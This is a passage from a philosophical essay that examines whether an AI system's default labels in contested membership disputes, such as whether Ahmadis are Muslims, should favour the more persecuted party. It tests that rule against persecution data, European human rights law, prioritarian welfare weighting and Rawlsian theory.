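Pew Research Center gives Pakistan 7.1 for government restrictions and 7.5 for social hostilities, both very high. The law puts much of the burden on Ahmadis, since the Penal Code's ban on calling oneself a Muslim applies only to them.

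A count of deaths suggests instead that Sunnis are more vulnerable than Ahmadis. On 29 September 2023, a suicide bomber killed more than 50 people, presumably most of them Sunnis, at a procession for Muhammad's birthday in Mastung, Balochistan. Far fewer Ahmadis are murdered for their faith in all of Pakistan in a typical recent year.

But Pakistan has roughly 200 million Sunnis and about 500,000 Ahmadis, so one murdered Ahmadi represents the same risk per person as 400 murdered Sunnis. The deaths at Mastung therefore represent about an eighth of the risk per person that a single Ahmadi murder does. Given the shootings of Ahmadis in 2024, the risk per person is very probably higher for them.

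In Britain, where Pew's scores are 3.2 and 2.8, no law singles out either group. The Home Office recorded 3,866 religious hate crimes against Muslims in England and Wales in the year to March 2024, or roughly one for every 1,000 of the about 3.9 million Muslims counted there in the 2021 census. The Ahmadi community puts its British membership at around 30,000, so about 30 offences a year would give it the same rate. The published figures don't separate Ahmadis from other Muslims, so they don't show which group has the higher rate.

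British Ahmadis may be more exposed than Sunnis. Someone who attacks Muslims out of hatred is unlikely to distinguish between the two, so Ahmadis share the risk that Sunnis face. They also face a danger from some Sunnis. In 2016 Tanveer Ahmed, a Sunni from Bradford, murdered the Ahmadi shopkeeper Asad Shah in Glasgow because he believed that Shah had insulted Islam by claiming to be a prophet. One murder is not enough to estimate how large this danger is.

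Far more Sunnis than Ahmadis suffer persecution worldwide. In Myanmar, 147,000 Rohingya, who are mostly Sunni, were living in displacement camps in 2023. In May of that year, an air strike on a mosque in Sudan's West Darfur region killed 280 people. Ahmadis also suffered serious attacks. In January 2023, gunmen in northern Burkina Faso shot nine Ahmadi men at their mosque after they refused to renounce their beliefs. Comparing the risk per person would require a reliable figure for the number of Ahmadis worldwide, but published estimates differ by many millions.

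The result depends on what the developer decides to measure.

| Measure | Pakistan | Britain | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | Sunnis | Sunnis | Sunnis |
| Harm per person | Ahmadis | Unknown, perhaps Ahmadis | Unknown |
| Laws that single out the group | Ahmadis | Neither | Depends on the country |
| Harm done by the other party | Ahmadis | Ahmadis | Ahmadis |

The assessment also depends on the period it covers. In May 2010, gunmen killed more than 80 people at two Ahmadi mosques in Lahore, and a count of deaths that starts in 2011 leaves them out. A developer who looked only at the lull in late 2025 would have found no reported incidents. Pew's latest scores are still for 2023. A long enough period would include Pakistan's early years, when an Ahmadi, Zafarullah Khan, was foreign minister.

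Total harm is the easiest of these measures to reject because it will nearly always favour the larger group. Choosing between the others is harder. There is a good reason to count only harm connected with the dispute, since nothing an AI system says about Ahmadis will make a Rohingya family in a camp any safer. By that measure, Ahmadis are the more persecuted party in all three places. But this changes the rule from favouring the more persecuted party to favouring the party more persecuted over this question, which will usually be the claimant group because the excluding group usually has more power.

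If vulnerability differs between Pakistan and Britain, an AI system that applies the rule strictly might classify Ahmadis as Muslims for users in Pakistan but take no position for users in Britain. Neither side in the dispute thinks that an Ahmadi's religion depends on where the person asking lives. A developer could avoid this by setting one default for the whole world, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each country.

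### Messianic Jews and minorities within minorities

In the Messianic dispute, the excluding group has been persecuted far more. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews, after many centuries of expulsions, massacres and forced baptisms. Jews make up less than 1% of the world's population, but they were harassed in 98 countries in 2023, up from 90 the year before. If the dispute were tied, a rule based on either past persecution or present hostility would favour exclusion.

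Both parties share some of this history. Nazi law defined Jews by descent, so the Nazis also murdered Jews who had become Christians. Messianic Jews of Jewish descent can fairly say that their families were among the victims, and an antisemite today is unlikely to spare them because of what they believe about Jesus. But many members of Messianic congregations come from Christian families and don't have this history.

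Comparing the harm each party has suffered from the other gives a different answer. Messianic Jews are a small minority in Israel. In 1989, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that a Messianic couple could not immigrate as Jews under the Law of Return, because their belief in Jesus made them members of another religion. In 2008, a bomb disguised as a holiday gift badly injured Ami Ortiz, the teenage son of a Messianic pastor. An Israeli court later convicted a Jewish extremist of planting it. Jewish Israelis have not suffered comparable violence from Messianic Jews.

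Jewish critics could reply that this measure takes too narrow a view of the dispute. For centuries, Christians pressed Jews to accept Jesus and sometimes killed those who refused. Many Jews see Messianic outreach as a continuation of that pressure, and to them an AI system that called belief in Jesus a form of Judaism would be taking the missionaries' side. It is reasonable to count a group's experience of forced conversion when deciding which beliefs fall outside its religion. Messianic Jews would object that they never forced anyone to convert, which is true of the modern movement. So even if a comparison counted only harm connected with the dispute, people could disagree about which harm that includes.

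Political theorists call groups in the Messianic Jews' position internal minorities, or minorities within minorities. Leslie Green argued in *Internal Minorities and Their Rights* (1994) that people who defend the rights of minority groups should also defend the smaller minorities inside them, who may have little protection from the group's leaders. Ayelet Shachar argued in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) that when a state gives a minority more authority over its own affairs, it can leave the minority's weaker members worse off.

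A membership default can have the same effect. If an AI system followed the Jewish bodies, it would support a small people against outsiders who want to redefine its religion, but it would also add to the pressure on a smaller group. Sunnis in Britain are in a similar position, since they are a minority in the country but far outnumber Ahmadis.

A small group can also hold more power than a large one. *Out of Sight Out of Mind* (Elsafoury and Hartmann, 2025), a study of bias in 23 language models against 270 marginalised groups, distinguishes minorities by number from minorities by power. A system that judged vulnerability by population would be wrong about Syria's Alawites, a small minority that supplied the ruling elite from the 1970s until December 2024, and about Black South Africans, who were a majority without power under apartheid.

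An AI system's own training text would be no better a guide. In Elsafoury and Hartmann's tests, Arabic models that fill in missing words showed high religious and ethnic bias against both marginalised and dominant groups, so hostility in a model's output does not reliably show which group is vulnerable.

### Bahá'ís in Iran

The Bahá'í faith grew out of a movement within Shia Islam in nineteenth-century Iran. Iran's constitution recognises Christians, Jews and Zoroastrians as religious minorities, but not Bahá'ís. The authorities executed more than 200 Bahá'ís after the 1979 revolution and still bar members of the faith from public universities and many jobs. In 2024, Human Rights Watch concluded that this treatment amounts to the crime against humanity of persecution.

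The rule applies only when a group's membership is contested, however severe the persecution. It would be a serious mistake to count Bahá'ís as Muslims because they are persecuted, since Bahá'ís say that theirs is an independent religion. Iran's authorities also deny that Bahá'ís are Muslims, though for hostile reasons, so the two sides agree about membership.

The rule as stated gets this right, because it follows the more persecuted party's own position. But a system that applied it automatically could wrongly treat the Bahá'ís like the Ahmadis if its database recorded only that each group had roots in Islam and had suffered severe persecution. The system has to find out what each party says about itself before it compares their vulnerability.

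The Bahá'í case also shows that a forced choice can leave out the right answer. In January 2020, Iran removed the option "other religions" from the application form for its national identity card. Bahá'ís then had to claim one of the four recognised religions or go without a card that people need for everyday business such as banking. The only good solution was to add a label, because no way of choosing among the four would have helped. An AI developer who controls the categories can often add one.

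The persecution indices are little help here too. Pew scores Iran at 8.7 for government restrictions, but that score also reflects how Iran treats other groups, including Kurdish Sunni clerics it punished for supporting protests. Pew's count of harassed groups includes Bahá'ís under "other religions", with Sikhs and Zoroastrians.

### The Cherokee Freedmen

The Cherokee Freedmen are descendants of Black people whom Cherokee citizens enslaved and of some free Black people who lived among the Cherokee. Their dispute concerns citizenship rather than religion, but it tests the comparison of harms better than any of the religious cases.

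In the 1830s, the United States drove the Cherokee from their land in the southeast. An estimated 4,000 of them died on the forced march west, known as the Trail of Tears. Enslaved Black people made the same journey. After the Civil War, the Cherokee Nation signed a treaty in 1866 that gave formerly enslaved people, known as Freedmen, and their descendants "all the rights of native Cherokees". In later decades the Nation denied many of them citizenship, and in 2007 its voters approved a constitutional amendment that restricted citizenship to people with Native ancestry on the official rolls. A US federal court ruled for the Freedmen in 2017. In 2021, the Cherokee Nation's Supreme Court ordered the words "by blood" removed from the Nation's laws.

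Those rulings mean the question is no longer close, and a system asked about it today should report the law. But suppose the two sides' cases had been equally strong in 2007. The excluding group had lost its land and thousands of lives, and the United States had spent much of the following century trying to break up its government. The claimant group had endured slavery and then segregation under Oklahoma law.

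There is no common unit for comparing the loss of a homeland with slavery. A developer could count deaths or compare present incomes, but that would rank the parties by whatever was easiest to count. The harms also had different sources. The United States did most of the harm to the Cherokee, while Cherokee slaveholders did part of the harm to the Freedmen. If the test is harm done by the other party, the Freedmen are clearly more vulnerable. But many Cherokee saw the dispute as being about self-government, and believed that outsiders who overruled them on citizenship were repeating an old wrong.

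That argument shouldn't settle the matter on its own, since the Cherokee Nation had agreed to the treaty that included the Freedmen. But it does show that what outsiders did to a party can give it a legitimate interest in deciding who belongs. A persecution score would measure the suffering without accounting for that interest.

### Vulnerability in European human rights law

The European Court of Human Rights uses vulnerability in a more limited way than the rule does. In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), a man with manic depression had automatically lost his right to vote under Hungary's constitution because a court had placed him under partial guardianship. The European Court found that this violated the right to free elections. It said that a state needs "very weighty reasons" to restrict the basic rights of a particularly vulnerable group that has suffered considerable discrimination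 in the past. The Court was concerned that old prejudices could lead to laws based on stereotypes, with no assessment of the individual.

The Court has also applied the idea to Roma, asylum seekers and people living with HIV. Lourdes Peroni and Alexandra Timmer studied this line of cases in *Vulnerable Groups* (2013), and they describe the Court's concept of vulnerability as relational, particular and based on harm. It is relational because the Court looks at how social conditions and institutions make a group vulnerable, and particular because the Court picks out certain groups instead of treating everyone as vulnerable. The harms include prejudice and material deprivation. Peroni and Timmer largely welcome the approach, but warn that it can stigmatise the people it is meant to help and can treat members of a group as if they were all alike.

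Their analysis supports part of the rule, because it explains why a long history of contempt can matter even without recent attacks, and why a group's size isn't enough to make it vulnerable. But the Court asks whether one group is vulnerable in relation to the state, and doesn't have to rank that group against another. Jews and Messianic Jews could both qualify as vulnerable, as could the Cherokee and the Freedmen, and the doctrine wouldn't determine which of them should prevail. A finding of vulnerability also doesn't decide a case. The Court examines the state's reasons more strictly, but the state can still win.

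Applied more closely to AI, the doctrine would require a developer to have stronger reasons for any default that contradicts a vulnerable group's account of itself. If both parties were vulnerable, the developer would need strong reasons for choosing either label, which favours an answer that attributes each label to those who use it.

The bioethicist Florencia Luna objects to labelling whole groups as vulnerable. In *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability: Layers Not Labels* (2009), she criticises research guidelines that list vulnerable populations, such as the poor or people in prison. She thinks of vulnerability as layers that depend on a person's situation. For example, a woman in a country that denies reproductive rights has one layer of vulnerability, and another if she is also poor, but being a woman does not by itself make her vulnerable. Layers can be added or removed, so the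 same person may be vulnerable in one place and not in another.

The label "persecuted group" doesn't show how an Ahmadi's vulnerability changes with where she lives. In Lahore, she is vulnerable to both the criminal law and hostile neighbours. If she moves to London, she escapes the first and probably much of the second, but she now faces people who hate Muslims. A Sunni who moves with her faces them too.

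In later work, Luna proposed dealing first with the layers that do the most damage, especially those that set off others. This suggests that the developer of an AI system could ask which layers its output might make worse, rather than compare everything the two groups have suffered, as the rule does. A public statement that Ahmadis are not Muslims could lend support to people who want to prosecute them. Where any label would make people easier to find, the safest choice may be not to record the information. But Luna's approach works best when someone knows the person's circumstances, and a developer has to set a default for people they will never meet.

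### Acting only when the gap is clear

A defender of the rule can accept most of this and reply that the rule need not rank every pair of groups. It could apply only when one group is clearly more vulnerable than the other. Doctors can tell that a patient with a heart attack needs help before one with a sprained ankle, even if they have no scale for ranking two broken arms.

This is a good reply to the claim that vulnerability can't be measured at all. Within Pakistan, the Ahmadis are more persecuted whether we compare legal treatment, the risk per person or the harm each party does to the other. Only total harm gives the opposite result, and there is an independent reason to reject that measure. A developer could therefore require every defensible measure to agree before the rule applies.

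It is hard to say how many disputes this test would leave undecided, because nobody has compiled a list of membership disputes with comparable scores for both sides. It would leave most of the cases discussed so far undecided. The Messianic, Cherokee and Latter-day Saint cases fail the test because different measures favour different parties. In the Latter-day Saint case, for example, the governor of Missouri ordered in 1838 that Mormons be driven from the state or exterminated, but Open Doors estimates that 388 million Christians worldwide face high levels of persecution and discrimination today. The Bahá'í case isn't a dispute. Only the Ahmadi case remains, where the gap between the parties is clear in Pakistan but less certain elsewhere. Some of these cases were chosen for their difficulty, so the proportion of all disputes left undecided could be lower.

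A rough calculation shows how much measurement error alone could matter. Suppose a developer had a vulnerability score for every group, and a share r of the variation in scores reflected real differences while the rest was error. Suppose also that the scores were normally distributed and the two parties' scores were independent. If the developer acted only on gaps too large to attribute to error at the usual 95% level, the share of disputes left undecided would be the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −1.96√(1 − r) and +1.96√(1 − r).

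Pew Research Center reports a score of 0.72 for agreement between its coders and 0.91 for how well the items in its Government Restrictions Index fit together. These scores give a plausible range for r, though neither measures it exactly. About 70% of disputes would be undecided if r were 0.72, and about 44% if it were 0.91.

The true share could be lower, since many disputes are between a small group and a powerful majority, and the gap between them tends to be wide. It could also be higher, because the calculation assumes that everyone agrees on what to measure. The Ahmadi table suggests that disagreement about what to measure is a bigger problem than coding errors.

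The reply has two further problems. When the rule doesn't settle a forced choice, the system still needs a label, so the developer must have another default, which may end up deciding more cases than the rule does. A gap can also look small because nobody could investigate it. Pew Research Center leaves North Korea out of its indices because outsiders can't get enough information, although its sources describe the government as among the most repressive in the world. A group that suffers in a closed country may have no score. If the rule applies only to well-documented gaps, it will help groups whose persecution is visible and miss some whose persecution is worse. A developer should at least record "unknown" separately from "close", so that a lack of reports doesn't count as evidence that a group is safe.

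## The prioritarian case for the rule

An AI system needs a reason to side with the persecuted, even if it can measure persecution perfectly. One reason is that harming people who are already badly off is worse than harming people who are doing well. Prioritarianism, a view in moral philosophy, holds more generally that a benefit matters more morally the worse off its recipient is. Its defenders mostly had income, health and education in mind, so applying it to religious labels extends their arguments in ways they might not accept.

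### Parfit's Priority View

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave the view its best-known statement in a 1991 lecture. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) starts from Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to the city, where the handicapped child can get special treatment, or to the suburbs, where the healthy child will flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburbs than the other child would from the city, but Nagel thought that helping the handicapped child was still more urgent.

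Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, assign numbers to a version of this case. In the city the healthy child has a lifetime well-being of 60 and the disabled child 39. In the suburbs the figures are 70 and 30. A utilitarian, who adds up well-being, chooses the suburbs because the total there is 100, compared with 99 in the city.

Parfit distinguishes two reasons for choosing the city. An egalitarian thinks it bad in itself that one child is worse off than the other. A prioritarian cares about how badly off the disabled child is in absolute terms, and would think his treatment just as urgent if he had no sibling. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

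Egalitarians and prioritarians disagree when the only way to equality is to make the better off worse off. If every sighted person went blind, the inequality between the sighted and the blind would disappear. An egalitarian has to call that an improvement in one respect, but a prioritarian doesn't. If an AI system won't say whether Ahmadis are Muslims, its developer could level down in a similar way by having it refuse to call Sunnis Muslims too. If this did nothing for Ahmadis, a prioritarian would see nothing good in it.

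Parfit's focus on absolute levels fits the rule awkwardly, because the rule depends on which party is *more* persecuted. If both parties are in a terrible condition, a prioritarian thinks that both have strong claims and that the slightly worse-off party's claim is only slightly stronger, but the rule decides entirely in that party's favour.

### The formula and its weights

Economists had reached a similar idea earlier. According to Otsuka and Voorhoeve's history of the view, Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson independently proposed formulas in which extra income adds less social value the more a person already has. Amartya Sen then suggested applying the idea to well-being instead of income. Matthew Adler, a law professor, has since built a method of policy evaluation on it. Voorhoeve describes the core idea of Adler's book as designing large-scale policies to maximise the expected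 value of a prioritarian sum.

On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, that sum is

W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where each w is one person's lifetime well-being and g is a strictly increasing and strictly concave function. "Increasing" means that more well-being is always better. "Concave" means that each further unit adds less than the one before.

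The Atkinson family is a standard choice for g:

g(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or the logarithm of w when γ = 1.

The number γ sets the strength of the priority. A small change in the well-being of someone at level w has a weight of w^(−γ). At γ = 0 every unit counts the same, which is utilitarianism. At γ = 1, the logarithmic form, the weight is 1/w, so a unit counts four times as much at level 10 as at level 40. In Nagel's case the logarithms sum to 7.76 for the city and 7.65 for the suburbs, so the logarithmic form ranks the city higher, as Nagel does.

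These weights depend on where zero is. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, note that the standard Atkinson form requires a ratio scale, on which it makes sense to say that one person has four times the well-being of another. If the zero point moves down by 10, people at levels 10 and 40 are now at 20 and 50, and the weight ratio drops from 4 to 2.5 although nobody's life has changed. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, following Adler, set zero at a life that is neither better nor worse for the person than never existing. No persecution index has such a zero, so a developer can't get meaningful weights by putting Pew's country scores into the formula.

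Prioritarianism does not fix the value of γ either. Parfit thought that we have to judge how much priority the worse off should get, and that a large enough benefit to the better off can outweigh a smaller benefit to the worse off.

### What the weights do to the threshold

Without weighting, the threshold for including a group is I / (I + E), where I is the harm of wrongful inclusion and E is the harm of wrongful exclusion. The threshold is 0.5 when the two are equally harmful. Suppose that wrongful exclusion harms a claimant group at level 10 and wrongful inclusion harms an excluding group at level 40. The logarithmic form then gives E four times as much weight as I, which lowers the threshold to 0.2. If the groups' levels are reversed, the threshold rises to 0.8.

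| γ | Weight at level 10 relative to level 40 | Threshold if the claimant group is worse off | Threshold if the excluding group is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

A tie band that extends 0.05 on either side of the threshold is narrow compared with these shifts. When the creed counted for 70% in the earlier example, the Latter-day Saints' case scored only 0.29, far from a tie. A group with that score whose members lived at level 10 would still count as Christian on the logarithmic form. Prioritarian weighting therefore does far more than break ties, and someone who accepts it has to explain why the rule should be limited to ties.

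Prioritarianism holds that a smaller benefit to someone worse off can matter more than a larger one to someone better off, so priority is not by nature a tie-breaker. In Nagel's case, a parent who used priority only to break exact ties would have to choose the suburbs, because a benefit of 100 is larger than one of 99.

A better explanation is that well-being isn't the only thing that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes clear that a prioritarian need not think the right act is always the one with the best outcome, because moral constraints may also count. One such constraint might be that an AI system should not give an answer that the better reasons clearly oppose, however much good the answer would do. Inside the tie band, neither answer is clearly opposed, so priority can decide. This would explain why the rule uses priority only there, and it seems the most defensible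 reading. But then a principle about honesty settles every dispute outside the band, and prioritarianism doesn't justify that part of the rule.

Another argument for using the rule to break ties is that this requires less agreement. Suppose a dispute is exactly tied and each mistake would affect equally many people by the same amount. Changing the label from exclusion to inclusion then moves a fixed amount of expected well-being from better-off people to worse-off ones. Under what economists call the Pigou–Dalton principle, such a transfer is an improvement as long as it doesn't reverse which side is better off. Adler treats this principle as a defining commitment of prioritarianism, and many egalitarians accept it too. People who disagree about the value of γ could therefore still agree on the label.

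Prioritarianism and the rule agree slightly less once the rule covers a band of near-ties instead of only exact ties. With equal costs and a band from 0.45 to 0.55, a prioritarian would follow the rule throughout the band only if the weight ratio were above 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. On the logarithmic form, if the better-off party is at level 40, the worse-off party would have to be below about level 33. If it were at 38, the weighted threshold would be 0.49, and the rule would include a group at 0.46 that a prioritarian would leave out. This is a reason to apply the rule only where the gap in vulnerability is clear, even if developers could measure vulnerability without error.

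### When numbers outweigh priority

The rule compares how persecuted two parties are, but it doesn't account for how much the label would harm each person or how many people it would harm. A prioritarian has to consider both.

Suppose that excluding a group would lower the well-being of each of its 10,000 members from 10 to 9, while including it would lower the well-being of each of 1,000,000 people in the excluding group from 40 to 39.95. Unweighted, the smaller group's total loss is 10,000 units and the larger group's is 50,000. On the logarithmic form, the losses are about 1,054 and 1,251. Giving priority to the worse off closes most of the gap, but the larger group still has the stronger claim. A principle that gave weight only to the worst off, as Rawls's difference principle does in its own field, would favour the smaller group however many people were on the other side.

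The result is sensitive to γ. The smaller group's loss outweighs the larger group's once γ is a little above 1.1, and counts for more than three times as much at γ = 2. Nobody has shown that γ should be 1 rather than 1.2, so a developer who reported the logarithmic result (γ = 1) as the prioritarian answer would be overstating the case for it.

Whether this example contradicts the rule depends on how the developer defined a tie. If E and I are total losses, the unweighted threshold, where the raw expected losses are equal, is 50,000/60,000, or about 0.83. Any amount of priority then favours the smaller group, as the rule does. But a developer might well have called the two mistakes equally bad without considering how many people each affects, and put the threshold at 0.5. The weighted threshold is about 0.54, so at 0.5 a logarithmic prioritarian excludes the group while the rule includes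 it. The prioritarian argument therefore supports the rule only if someone has already added up the losses across everyone affected, which is a lot to require before using a tie-breaker.

In Pakistan, Sunnis outnumber Ahmadis by about 400 to 1. For illustration, we can put Ahmadis at level 10 and Sunnis at 40. If the label affected every member of both groups, an average Ahmadi's loss would have to be more than 100 times an average Sunni's before the logarithmic sum favoured the Ahmadis. But most Sunnis will never see what an AI system says about Ahmadis, and many who do will lose nothing they would notice. An Ahmadi who goes to prison loses a great deal, so the result depends almost entirely on what a label can lead to.

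### Whether a label is a benefit

Prioritarianism is a view about benefits, and it isn't obvious that a classification is a benefit. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, separate two tasks that automated systems often combine. For example, an employment agency might predict which jobseekers will still be out of work in six months, and then decide who gets a place on a support programme. A prioritarian agency would give the scarce places to the jobseekers for whom they have the most moral value, but adjusting the prediction out of sympathy would not create more places.

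Answering "Are Ahmadis Muslims?" looks more like the agency's prediction than its decision, because the label "Muslim" isn't a scarce good to be distributed. On this view, priority belongs in deciding what to do for Ahmadis after the system has classified them as accurately as it can.

That objection is strong against anyone who thinks a group can earn membership by suffering. It is weaker if the rule only chooses an output when the reasons run out, because publishing an output is an act and it has effects. Parfit allows benefits to include health, education and other goods besides happiness, so a label can matter to a prioritarian through anything it does to someone's life. There are several ways in which it might:

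- A reader finds that a system she relies on rejects her account of her own religion. The hurt may be small, but it can recur, and a Sunni who thinks the system has misrepresented Islam may feel it too.
- Other people act on the answer. A school might cite it when turning a child away, or a cleric when calling for an arrest.
- An institution uses the label to distribute something, such as burial plots or places on a scholarship for Muslims. Here the classification really does allocate a scarce good.
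- A database entry makes people easy to find, whichever label they have.
- The label hides a danger. An official sorting asylum claims by religion might see "Muslim" beside the name of an Ahmadi from Pakistan and assume that he belongs to the majority.
- Being called a Muslim exposes an Ahmadi to prosecution.

In the last two cases, inclusion hurts the claimant group. Suppose an AI writing tool follows the rule and describes an Ahmadi shopkeeper in Lahore as a Muslim in a short biography it drafts for him. If he posts it under his own name, he may have published evidence for a charge under Section 298-C. This is an inference from the statute, not a reported case. A chatbot's general statement that Ahmadis are Muslims carries much less of this risk because it names nobody.

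The rule's third step adopts the more persecuted party's position, assuming that this is good for the party's members. That is usually a fair assumption for general statements. But an Ahmadi can sincerely want the world to call him a Muslim and still need his own file not to list him as one. Prioritarians would look at how the label affects him, so they could oppose calling him a Muslim in a personal record even though they recommend calling Ahmadis Muslims in an encyclopedia-style answer.

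### Persecuted groups and their comfortable members

Parfit's view concerns individuals, and each w in the formula belongs to one person. He notes that Nagel, Rawls and many others apply such principles to whole individual lives. The rule, however, compares groups, and some members of persecuted groups are well off. A successful Ahmadi surgeon in London may be far better off than a Sunni labourer in Lahore, in which case a prioritarian would favour the labourer.

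Averages don't solve the problem. Suppose that a fifth of a persecuted group live at level 10 and the rest, many of them abroad, at level 60, while everyone in the excluding group lives at 40. The persecuted group is better off on average, at 50. Yet on the logarithmic form, a small loss spread evenly over its members counts for a third more than the same loss to the other group, because the people at level 10 have so much weight. If the label reaches only the members at level 60, the loss counts for a third less, and priority goes to the excluding group. This could happen, since members who live abroad may be freer to ask a chatbot about their religion. A developer would have to average the weights of the people the label affects, and a persecution score for the whole group doesn't provide that.

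A defender can reply that a default applies to everyone at once, so developers have to use some proxy for who is worse off, and persecution is often a good one. It probably is in Pakistan, where even a rich Ahmadi is subject to the Penal Code's restrictions on Ahmadis and can fear for his children on the way to worship. It is a much weaker proxy in Britain, where the law doesn't single out Ahmadis.

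A further mismatch would remain even with better data. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off over their whole lives from people who have more urgent needs at the moment. In his example, we must choose between treating a painful illness that occasionally afflicts the rich and subsidising holidays for the poor. The treatment would bring little relief, and the holidays would be the greater benefit. Someone who still chooses the treatment gives priority to urgent needs rather than to people who are worse off. Parfit doesn't find that absurd, but he sets it aside as a different view. Richard Arneson, another defender of prioritarianism, measures a person's level over her whole life, as the formula does.

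Persecution, like the rich patient's illness, is an urgent evil that can strike someone whose life is otherwise good, so a rule that considers only persecution will sometimes favour people whose lives have gone well on the whole. Many people would accept this because they think nobody should face prison for a belief, however pleasant the rest of his life has been. That position is reasonable, but it draws on ideas about rights and urgent needs more than on Parfit's view.

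Past persecution fits prioritarianism even less well, because no label can benefit people who are dead. A prioritarian can count a survivor's suffering, which lowers her lifetime wellbeing, and the fear a descendant may live in because of what happened to her family. But the millions of murders add no weight beyond their effects on living people. Someone who thinks they should is probably relying on an idea of what a people is owed. In their catalogue of principles, Kuppler and colleagues use favouring historically marginalised groups as an example of desert, while their example of prioritarianism is ranking jobseekers by their own hardship or social exclusion. Anyone arguing from desert would have to explain why an AI developer, who usually did none of the harm, should be the one to repair it.

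### Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection

The most discussed recent attack on Parfit's view is Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009), which argues that prioritarians go wrong when only one person's interests are at stake. Their later example adapts Nagel's case to a single child, Cathy, who is equally likely to develop the disability or stay healthy. The city would give her a well-being of 60 if healthy and 39 if disabled, an expected 49.5. The suburbs would give her 70 or 30, an expected 50. Anyone thinking only of Cathy's interests would choose the suburbs. A prioritarian who weights final outcomes would choose the city, because he gives more weight to a gain from 30 to 39 than to a gain from 60 to 70.

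Otsuka and Voorhoeve find this unreasonable. When Ann and Ben are two different children, Ben can complain that he loses so that Ann can gain. Cathy has no such complaint, because the risk of loss and the chance of gain are both hers. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think prioritarians miss this difference by applying the same weights to both cases.

Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that their verdict about one person is an intuition others need not share. In their original medical version, a person has equal chances of a very severe and a slight impairment and is indifferent between a treatment for each. Porter finds it quite natural to choose the treatment for the severe impairment simply because it is severe.

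Parfit himself answers in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012) with a case about two strangers. Either Tom is very badly off and Ted very well off, or the reverse, and the two possibilities are equally likely. We can give a benefit to whoever is badly off or a slightly larger one to whoever is well off. Otsuka agrees that we should help the one who is badly off, although the other policy has the higher expected benefit for each man. If Ted is removed from the case, Tom's prospects stay the same, and he can make the same complaint if he turns out to be badly off and gets nothing. Parfit can't see why the complaint would be justified only when Ted is there.

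Otsuka and Voorhoeve measure well-being so that the prospect with the higher expected well-being is always better for the person. In *Notes to Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, Adler and Holtug (2025) consider a more technical way to avoid the conflict, which is to drop that assumption. Suppose instead that how good a prospect is for a person depends on the expected value of a concave function of her well-being, which gives extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes. Given some other standard premises, the moral ranking is then prioritarian with the same function. Cathy's interests and the prioritarian's advice would no longer conflict, although the extra weight on bad outcomes would be part of prudence as well as morality.

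The debate remains open. *In defense of priority (and equality)* argues that prioritarianism can escape the objection only by giving up some of its opposition to egalitarianism. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, discusses one of Otsuka's own cases, in which it is egalitarianism that seems unable to give the intuitive answer.

Whether Parfit or Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right hardly matters for most membership disputes. The two groups want incompatible labels, and both views give priority to the worse off when different people's interests conflict. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's egalitarianism may even fit the rule better than Parfit's view does, because they think being worse off *than others* matters in itself, and the rule also compares one group with another.

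The objection does apply to personal records, where the same person can receive the benefit and face the danger. Suppose that an Ahmadi at well-being level 10 would gain 0.1 units from a profile that calls her a Muslim, with a 1% chance that it instead leads to a prosecution that takes her down to level 2. Her expected well-being rises to about 10.02, but the expected logarithm falls from 2.303 to 2.296, so a logarithmic prioritarian would leave the label off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would include it if she were considered in isolation, because it is in her expected interest. But they accept that inequality with other people can count when she is not considered in isolation. An Ahmadi in Pakistan is likely to be worse off than most people around her, so an egalitarian also has a reason for caution. Where she can choose the label herself, the developer should let her, and the philosophical disagreement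 then matters only for people whom a system classifies without asking.

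## The Rawlsian case for the rule

The American philosopher John Rawls began with a procedure, not with a claim about how much benefits matter, as prioritarians do. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what principles people would agree on if none of them could set the terms to favour themselves. If people in that position would want AI systems to favour the more persecuted party, the rule would have a justification that doesn't depend on a formula for weighing well-being.

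### The original position

Rawls called this imagined meeting the original position. The parties to it choose principles for their society from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics, psychology and social organisation, but not their own class, race, gender, talents or generation. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) notes that they don't know their religion either. Someone who could turn out to be a Sunni or an Ahmadi has no motive to write rules that suit only one group.

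Rawls argued that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, including liberty of conscience. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if the better positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. This last requirement is the difference principle. The liberties take priority, so a society may not restrict anyone's freedom of worship to raise incomes, even those of the poor.

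To reach the difference principle, the parties reason by maximin, which means comparing the options by their worst outcomes and taking the one whose worst outcome is best. Rawls didn't recommend such caution for everyday choices. According to Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, he thought it made sense under three conditions:

- The parties can't assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy.
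- They care little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes far below that guarantee.

Communitarians, in Neuman's summary, object that the parties behind the veil have no social attachments to reason from. This objection has some force in a membership dispute, because people who have forgotten their religion can't say what belonging to it involves. They can agree on a fair way to handle the question "Are Ahmadis Muslims?", but they can't answer it.

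### The difference principle

In a passage that *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes, Rawls applies the difference principle to income, wealth and organisations that use "differences in authority and responsibility". Whether Latter-day Saints are Christians is a different kind of question, so the rule is not simply the difference principle applied to labels, even though "follow the more persecuted party" sounds like "benefit the least advantaged".

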